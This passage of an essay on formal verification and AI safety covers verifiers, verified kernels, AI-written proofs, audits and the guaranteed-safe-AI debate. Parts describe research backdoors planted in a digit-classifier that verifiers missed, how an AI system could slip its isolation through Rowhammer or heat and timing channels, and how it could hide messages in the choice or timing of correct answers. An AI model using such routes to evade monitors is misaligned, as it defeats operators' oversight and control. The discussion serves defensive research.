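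To test real verifiers, researchers planted backdoors in a network that labels handwritten digits. One version contains a unit that adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again, which gives 512. If the machine adds 2⁵³ before the ones and subtracts it at the end, rounding discards each 1 and the result is 0. A result of 0 switches on the backdoor, which changes the network's answers.

None of the eight computing environments tested added the numbers in the order that triggers this backdoor. A version with an easier trigger did respond to its environment. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, the network labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but 0.11 per cent when it processed them one by one.

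Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, some of them in several configurations. All eight missed both the backdoor with the 512 ones and another that depended on whether the machine used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. One of the verifiers was beta-CROWN, the branching method inside the verifier that won the 2026 competition.

An attacker has to plant a backdoor like this, since ordinary training is unlikely to put 2⁵³ next to 1. In the braking network, rounding matters mainly where the scores for "brake" and "carry on" are almost equal, and engineers can allow for it. When a computer adds n numbers, in any order, the error is at most about

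(n − 1) × u × S,

where S is the sum of the numbers' sizes and u is the largest relative error in one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For 100 numbers no larger than 1, the error is at most 0.0006. Suppose the verifier adds up such errors through all the layers and finds that they can't shift the scores by more than 0.005. If "brake" wins by at least 0.01 everywhere it should, no order of addition can change the command. In the network with the 512 ones, S is about 2⁵⁴, so the same formula gives a possible error of about 1,000 and the verifier would correctly decline to certify the network.

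Bounds of this kind are loose for large networks because the errors grow from layer to layer. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verifiers will instead have to rely on strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. This is easy to arrange for a small network on its own processor but harder on a shared server. If a dozen robots send camera images to one graphics processor, and it groups images that arrive together, the size of each group depends on what the other robots are doing. Traffic in another aisle can then change how the server adds up the numbers for this robot's image, and no specification of the camera network includes that influence.

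### Bugs at the edges of verified code

A verified program also has to exchange data with unverified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and feeding the systems disordered network traffic and disk errors.

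| Where the bug lay | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool accepts an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires the system to carry out each request only once |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. In Verdi, this code relied on one call to the operating system returning a client's whole request. The operating system can return only part of a request, and when it did, the server failed while interpreting the fragment.

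Chapar's algorithm was proved correct for a network that never duplicates messages, but its servers used a type of connection that doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a warehouse robot has the same bug, and the dispatcher sends it the message "aisle clear" and later "aisle blocked". Networks sometimes deliver a message twice. If a second copy of "aisle clear" arrives last, the robot would apply it again and drive into the blocked aisle.

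The proofs succeeded where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the most intricate part of the systems. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many. The faulty interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines of code. However, the study covered only three systems and left out bugs in the operating systems, the core of the verifiers and the hardware, so it isn't evidence that those layers are safe.

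Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes a related gap in software that has a formal specification but no proof about its code. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification of its core, but programmers still introduce bugs when they turn it into a working product.

These results complicate Omohundro's plan to protect the world from AI systems by verifying the infrastructure they might attack. The supplier's database may provably handle every valid message while the code that turns network traffic into messages is unverified. In Verdi, a client could insert a line break and a second command into the name of the item it requested. The server carried out both commands, and later requests returned the wrong values. An AI agent looking for weaknesses would try inputs like this, and it needs to find only one interface that the proof doesn't cover.

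Testing suits these interfaces because they are small and engineers know what the proof assumes about them. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the interfaces but not the verified code, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The robot's engineers could do the same by sending late, repeated and truncated sensor readings to the braking program and checking that what it receives still matches the proof's assumptions.

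### What seL4 cost and how it held up

Verifying an operating system extends the proof to one of the largest layers. The best-known example is seL4, a deliberately small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs. Kleppmann reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and that its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work for each line of code.

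The proof established that the C code does what the kernel's specification describes, which is much stronger than showing that it doesn't crash. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine code were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled instructions.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which built flight software for a quadcopter and other vehicles and then tried to hack it. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) reports that expert teams couldn't compromise the quadcopter, and concludes that mathematical proof had made its software unbreakable. That conclusion is too strong, because a failed attack shows only that those attackers didn't find a way in. But the test was demanding. In one round, DARPA gave the attackers control of an ordinary Linux system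 on the aircraft, and seL4 kept them from reaching the flight controls.

This resembles an embedded agent, which also starts out inside the machine. If the warehouse robot's planner and its runtime monitor ran on seL4, the engineers could rely on the kernel's proof that the planner cannot write to the monitor's memory. They would not need to know how the planner works.

### Proofs about compiled code

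At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take more than 2,000 person-years. In 2026, language models reduced the work of writing proofs so much that several teams could verify compiled programs directly. Such a proof covers the instructions the compiler produced, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. This is worthwhile because testers have found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers.

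Anthropic and the company Theorem produced the largest example, proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. OpenNET reports that a proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. One of the bugs that Claude found was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the library write past the end of its reserved memory, which attackers can often exploit. For the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, Claude went beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the code follows the published standard.

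The machine model covers only programs that run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all their library code built in. Claude repaired some of the libraries, and a proof about a repaired library doesn't cover older copies that people still use. Claude couldn't prove some of the targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

Few people run the exact programs that the proofs cover. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most users have x86 or ARM processors and a different standard C library, glibc. The proofs are still good evidence about the versions most people run, because those versions come from the same source code. But anyone who relies on the proofs for an x86 machine adds the compiler and the C library back to the trusted base.

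Leip's project, which the security companies Zellic and V12 began in September 2026, targets x86 directly. It has produced a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program, from the moment the system starts it until it exits. Part of the difficulty is library code that programmers never see. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many different instructions as the simpler library in Anthropic's model does on RISC-V. glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the processor the team chose, compared with 14 in the simpler library.

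The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during this start-up phase, but limits what the program can do before then. It also assumes a specific processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. Leip lists these conditions, so a user can check most of them. The last is hard to check for a program in an embedded agent, because outside interference is what the agent's designers worry about.

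Google DeepMind's project concerned libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes specifications under human guidance and others search for proofs. The agents proved, for instance, that the two people in a conversation can verify each other's identity, and that stealing the current keys doesn't reveal earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and describe how ARM instructions behave. Those lines are 1/250 the length of the proofs but about three times the length of seL4's source code in 2009.

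DeepMind's researchers also tried the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the system identified those flaws and showed that the old versions couldn't pass. This is a useful test of the specification, because too weak a requirement might have let the faulty versions through.

| Project | Code | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof | Time |
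|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | The kernel does what its specification describes | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| 123 libraries (2026) | 239 entry points, compiled for RISC-V | The program exits normally | 180 million | A few weeks |
| Signal (2026) | One-to-one messaging, compiled for ARM | Messages stay secret and users can identify each other | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

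The times aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 figures are calendar time and exclude the cost of running the models. The proofs also differ in purpose, and a long proof may be longer than it needs to be. Even so, the effort has fallen enough to change which layers engineers can realistically verify.

Like the fuzz tests in Anthropic's project, the Signal proof covers a small program that calls the library in particular ways. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover all of libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists other omissions, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a secret from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses.

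All these proofs are about ordinary processors, and both Anthropic's model and Leip's allow only one thread. Large neural networks run on graphics processors, where thousands of threads work at once and the order of additions can vary. A verified library on an ordinary processor may correctly prepare the network's inputs and pass on its outputs, but the proof doesn't cover the calculation in between.

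### The chip and the room around it

A proof about machine instructions relies on the chip carrying them out as described and on memory keeping every stored number intact. Suppose the braking network has a weight of 0.5, stored as a 32-bit number. If a cosmic ray or an electrical fault flips the highest bit of its exponent, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The network will then almost certainly give the same command whatever the sensor reads.

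Software can cause such faults. On some memory chips, a program that reads the same rows of memory very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The program breaks no rule of the instruction set and never writes to memory that belongs to another program. The robot's planner could therefore alter the monitor despite a correct proof that the operating system keeps the planner out of the monitor's memory.

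Memory that detects and corrects errors reduces this risk, and so does running the network on three processors that vote on each command. If each processor gives a wrong command in one hour out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two fail in the same hour about three times in a million hours. But the processors share a warehouse, so a heatwave or a power fault could disable all three at once. If that happens in one hour out of 100,000, or ten times in a million hours, it is a larger risk than independent failures, and a calculation that assumed independence would leave it out.

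Most processor models also leave out heat and time, and describe only the results of each instruction. In such a model, a theorem that a key stays secret means that the key never appears in the program's outputs. An observer might still work out the key from the program's timing. Two programs that a verified kernel keeps apart can also communicate if one varies how hard it works and the other measures how warm or slow the chip becomes. This matters little for a braking network, but more for an AI system that might look for ways around its isolation. The safest remedy is again physical separation, with different machines and power supplies.

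No proof can remove this layer completely. Engineers can move the trusted base to a lower level by modeling the chip's circuits or the heat they give off, but they would still have to check that model against measurements of a real chip.

### Verified infrastructure under an unverified model

For companies that run large AI models, the infrastructure also has to protect the models from theft and tampering. In June 2026 the research organisation RAND published a study that, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

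RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for a data centre that could protect trained models against the most capable governments. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, some joined by links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. The protocols the parts use to communicate would have formal proofs. Proving these protocols correct is sensible, given where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

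RAND also conceived and funds Galois' *High Voltage*, a trial of AI-assisted verification on about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. The code sets up connections for WireGuard, a widely used system for private networks. At the pace of the seL4 proof, verifying it would take about 600 working days, and the project aims to finish much faster.

Developers have also begun to apply formal methods to the programs around language-model agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a Claude model translate the company's toolkit for building agents into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to fixes for 16 bugs, some of which appeared only when operations overlapped in time. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider the bugs real and the method valuable, but they stress that such a proof applies to the translation,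 which may differ from the code that runs. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this particular gap.

If all of this succeeded, and the warehouse ran its robots on a verified kernel, with verified libraries, in a data centre that nobody could break into, it would have good reason to believe that the network in the robot is the one that passed the nightly check, with every weight unchanged. The proof of the braking rule was missing that assurance.

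There is no such check to preserve for a language model that writes the robots' schedules. The kernel would run a harmful model as faithfully as a helpful one. If the model issued a command to delete the warehouse's records, a verified library could carry out the deletion and exit normally, as its theorem requires. If the model sent the records to a competitor, a verified messaging program would encrypt them correctly, and the encryption could hide them from the warehouse's monitors.

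Verified infrastructure can support a claim that doesn't depend on the model's choices, such as "no data leaves this network". Anthropic's cybersecurity tests relied on a claim like this. Operators can make such a claim only while they want the model cut off. A scheduling model that has to exchange orders with suppliers needs a connection to them, and whether it uses that connection to order shelves or to defraud someone depends on the model.

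## Judging a claim that an AI system is verified

Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse a new robot and advertises its braking as "formally verified". The owner learns very little from this phrase until the supplier explains what it proved and what it assumed. The owner can find out by asking the seven questions below in order. A poor answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant, since a perfect check of the wrong property is useless. The answers shown are ones the supplier might give for the braking network.

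| Question | Possible answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What property? | The network outputs "brake" near an obstacle ahead | Collisions while reversing |
| Over which inputs? | Readings up to 1.3 metres and speeds up to 2 metres per second | Higher speeds, such as on a ramp |
| In which environments? | Obstacles stand still, the sensor errs by at most 0.1 metres, and the brakes meet their minimum | Wet floors, and people who walk towards the robot |
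| For which version? | The network installed at delivery | Every network from later retraining |
| On which machine? | 32-bit arithmetic on the robot's own processor | Delays when the processor overheats |
| Checked by what? | A network verifier | Mistakes in the verifier |
| What happens when an assumption fails? | A monitor orders the robot to stop | Failures that the monitor notices too late |

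To answer the first question, the owner should ask to see the formal statement, and then ask how bad a robot could be and still satisfy it. If a robot that never moves satisfies it, the claim covers safety but not usefulness.

Advertisers can easily conflate the second and third questions. Proving a property for every input to a network doesn't prove how a machine using that network will behave in motion, as Bak and Tran showed when they found collisions with the ACAS Xu networks.

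The version includes more than the network's weights, because new instructions or a new tool can change what a system built around a language model does even if the weights stay the same. It also matters whether the owner can rerun the check or has to trust the supplier. The answer to the last question should include a time, because an alarm is useful only if the robot can still take a safe action when it sounds.

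When the system learns or affects its surroundings, the owner should also ask what could change each answer after the sale. For example, retraining replaces the verified version, and hard driving can heat the sensor until its errors exceed the stated limit.

### An audit in numbers

Suppose the supplier also claims that the robot's chance of a collision is less than 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) in any hour of operation. The figures here are invented. The supplier's documents contain a proof that the chance is at most 10⁻⁶ an hour as long as the environment model holds and the hardware works. The supplier puts the chance that the model fails at 10⁻⁴ an hour, and the chance that the hardware fails at 10⁻⁷ an hour.

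Every collision falls under at least one of these three headings, so the total chance is at most their sum:

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.011 × 10⁻⁴.

The documents therefore support a bound of about one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the advertised figure. The advertised figure might still be true, because the robot may get through most model failures without hitting anything, but the supplier hasn't shown that it does. For a fleet of 100 robots running day and night, the advertised figure allows, on average, at most one collision every 14 months, while the supported bound allows one every four days.

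The same sum shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change | Supported bound per hour | Compared with the advertised 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.011 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 times |
| A proof that rules out every collision within the model | 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 times |
| A monitor that prevents harm in 90 per cent of model failures | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times |
| A model that fails only once in a million hours | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times |

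A perfect proof would barely lower the bound, because the model accounts for 99 per cent of it. Even a perfect model and perfect hardware would leave no margin, because the proof's contribution alone equals the whole allowance of 10⁻⁶.

The owner should then ask where the 10⁻⁴ came from. If the model failed once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance of seeing no failure in 30,000 hours would be about 5 per cent. Such a record is therefore reasonable evidence for the figure, and one robot could collect it in about three and a half years. Supporting a figure of 10⁻⁶ in the same way would take one robot over 340 years. The record also has to come from instruments that would have detected a failure, and from conditions like those the robot will meet. Hours driven before a retraining are still evidence about the floor, but weaker evidence about anything that depends on how the robot drives.

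### The case for provable safety

Engineers can prove properties of a small braking network, but it is disputed whether proofs could also protect people from much more capable AI systems.

Tegmark and Omohundro think that nothing short of a proof of safety would be enough. Omohundro argues that a complex system without one probably has flaws, that powerful AI systems will find and exploit them, and that human testers can't match such a search. David Dalrymple makes a related point in the 2024 thesis he wrote as director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Testing can reveal a problem by finding a dangerous answer, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe on prompts nobody tried or in programs that users later build around it.

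*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) also argues that developers could reuse one environment model and one specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost. It adds that rival companies or governments could check each other's proofs without trusting each other.

Dickson (2024) makes the main written objection in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He begins with the lack of examples, arguing that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so such proofs would probably exist already if they were practical. His nearest example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers checked it with a formal tool called PropCheck, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about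 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

There were no examples partly because proofs like seL4's took years of expert work. The work required has fallen steeply since Dickson wrote, but the large proofs of 2026 are about compiled programs, the kind of result he expected formal verification to keep producing.

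Dickson also writes that advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect to prove failure rates of zero. This is a fair criticism of phrases such as "provably cannot", but it misdescribes much of the work. An example specification in the 2024 thesis requires the probability of harm to be below 10⁻⁴, and counts a person as harmed only if they would have been unharmed had the AI system done nothing.

### Physical models and missing data

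Dickson mainly objects that nobody can model the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, one would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of activity in a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data that nobody has. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took a team at Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

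Ammann replies that a safety proof needs a correct model but not an exact one. The braking proof, for example, assumes only a minimum deceleration. This answers the objection about starting data well, at least for systems like the braking robot, whose proof covers every starting gap above 1 metre.

The same method works less well for viruses. Ammann proposes to model each pairing of a protein that a virus could make with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether it could let the virus in. If no pairing could, the virus can't infect people. This needs far less computation than simulating a body, and the rule can be cautious, though Ammann accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But the rule covers only one way of causing harm. A DNA sequence that codes for a poison might pass, and so might one that someone inserts directly into human cells, an example Dickson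 gives. Ammann concedes that the full plan is too hard for current technology.

In a comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro explains that a board of experts would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would establish only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. He and Tegmark never proposed to calculate which sequences are safe. Engineers could plausibly prove the narrower claim, because it concerns the machine and involves no biology. Whether the listed sequences are harmless would still depend on the board's judgment. "Provably safe DNA synthesis" would therefore be a misleading name for the result, as an auditor would find by asking the first audit question.

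Dickson's other main example is a chatbot that spreads misinformation. Proving that a chatbot won't do this would require predicting who reads each answer and what they do with it, because even a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is unsuitable for chatbots. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well and that don't depend on tiny differences in starting conditions, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

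In a comment on Ammann's response, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework, complains that advocates limit the approach to well-understood areas when they defend its feasibility, but speak of AI in general when they argue for its importance. He calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Ammann argues that the approach is important because many narrow uses would add up, and because secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software but doesn't regard it as really an AI safety agenda. He is right that the arguments for feasibility and importance need to be about the same systems, because verifying a power grid, though valuable, doesn't show that anyone can verify the AI system that might attack it.

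In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that someone who proves safety relative to a model still has to show that the model matches the world, so the proof has only moved the problem. He would rather spend the effort on listing threats directly. The audit above partly supports him, since almost all the remaining risk was in the model. But writing the model down allowed the owner to find that risk. The assumption that Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had no internet connection went unchecked for months, and an explicit list of assumptions would have given someone a reason to test it.

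A runtime monitor can be useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that can fail. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the monitor would be pointless to such a person, which is mistaken for this reason. However, the monitor may detect the failure too late, as in the wet floor example.

Ammann mentions black-box simplex, a variant of the Simplex architecture that reduces this problem. Before each action, a program checks that the backup controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once, while recovery is still possible. The main controller therefore needs no long-term proof of its own, but the check still relies on the environment model.

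### Hidden messages in a correct answer

A capable AI system might also satisfy a specification while using its answers to influence the people who read them. It could, for example, encode a message in unimportant details of an engineering design. Ammann suggests accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution is correct. The system could then either give that answer or decline, so each exchange would carry at most one bit of information.

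Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules were equally good, the choice among them could carry 10 bits, and a month of daily schedules could carry about 300. Ammann would allow multiple acceptable answers as long as the information they could carry was capped. But nobody knows how many bits are safe for a person to read. A commenter on her response points out that the system could also send information by answering some questions faster than others, which a limit on the content wouldn't prevent.

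### The machine in the proof

Dickson's last objection is that even if a proof is correct, a buyer may be unable to tell whether it describes the machine in front of them, which could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. The problem is worse for someone who uses a chatbot over the internet, because they can't inspect the computer that runs it. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continuous and intrusive inspections, which AI companies probably wouldn't accept.

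In 2025 Ammann answered that cryptography could tie a proof to a particular system, with tamper-resistant hardware to protect the link. This would work well for a network's weights. A short fingerprint can confirm that the robot is running the network the supplier verified, but it can't confirm that the brake pads are still thick enough. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists the problem among those that need more research. She writes that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it's about the system in question. Dickson's objection has held up well on this point, although it is a reason to carry out inspections rather than to give up on proofs.

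### When AI can help

Dickson accepted that AI would help people find proofs but doubted it would help much with models and specifications. He predicted that major help with the whole task would arrive only with superintelligent AI, which would be too late. Ammann expected ordinary AI assistants to speed up modelling much sooner, with people checking the results.

Automatic verification of software has improved quickly. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that its success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. He also described "vericoding", in which a language model writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. Vericoding succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Those rates are a year old, and the proofs that followed in 2026 were far larger.

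Tegmark uses vericoding to argue that people needn't deploy a powerful neural network directly, because they could run a verified program written by the network instead. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted this way grows as networks become more intelligent, which would make very capable AI easier to control. The success rates don't test this conjecture, because they measure how often a model could write a program to a given specification. Nobody has such a specification for recognising a pedestrian.

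Dickson was too pessimistic about AI help with models of existing software and specifications for contest problems, since language models now write both. But many of their drafts contained errors, which people found by running the software or using large collections of test cases. Neither method is easy to apply to human biology or a crowd, so his prediction still stands for the threats he cared about most.

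### How ARIA changed its programme

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was the largest public test of these ideas, and its plans have changed considerably. Under its 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to build a complete "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write models and specifications, search for proofs, and train a controller that could be verified. The programme hoped to show by its end that such a system could outperform existing methods in a valuable area such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials.

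Dalrymple's thesis also had a political goal. He hoped scientists would agree that gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe to use in under 15 years, while yielding more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. In his simplified game-theory model, countries and companies would then find it in their interest to wait.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
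| Specialised machine learning | A major project at a single institution | Cancelled |
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | One of three technical areas | The main technical investment, with a wider scope |
| First applications | Physical and operational systems, such as electricity grids and supply chains | Security-critical software |
| Route to lower risk | International agreement to use gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and accidents |

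ARIA had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, and had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon acquire most of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop, and that the programme would probably have chosen no team.

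His forecast was good. Within a year, Claude and Google DeepMind's system had produced proofs of millions of lines without any specialised model from ARIA. The tools are meant to let many AI agents work on proofs at once, in a database that stores a theorem only after checking its proof, while people review the specifications. ARIA intends to open-source the tools.

The programme now aims first at cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and air traffic control. ARIA's current call for proposals asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions about attackers. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. These attacks are a sensible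 way to look for failures that a proof does not cover, such as the interface bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced which teams it chose in the previous round.

The change of plan partly supports Dickson, because the programme now begins with software, where he thought formal verification worked. However, ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the poorer prospects for international agreement, and it doesn't report that physical modelling failed. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, but the programme, which ends in late 2027, has yet to show a gatekeeper controlling a physical system in regular use.

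The approach in the 2026 thesis still depends on AI. Besides writing proofs, the agents help people write specifications and models, which a proof checker can't judge. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how reliable and well aligned those agents are, and asks whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

### How specialists rated the research

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose areas that matched their expertise and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

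The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The survey had no item called "agent foundations", but it had separate items for embedded agency and decision theory.

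| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of ratings for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |

On average, the respondents leaned towards agreeing that formal verification and embedded agency were important, but were close to neutral on whether $10 million would achieve much. When O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two scores to rank the 76 areas with enough ratings, formal verification came 54th and embedded agency 59th, while monitoring language-model agents came fourth.

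The differences among the first four rows are too small to mean much. With 11 ratings, one person changing an answer from 3 to 5 would raise the average by 0.18. Respondents disagreed more about verifiable architectures, which included guaranteed safe AI, than about any other area in the survey, and the average doesn't show this. The two-year limit on tractability also puts long-term theoretical work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

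The ratings also predate the machine-written proofs of 2026. Those proofs might raise the tractability score for formal verification today, at least among people who had software in mind. They would be a weaker reason to change the score for embedded agency, where the main obstacle has been working out what to prove.
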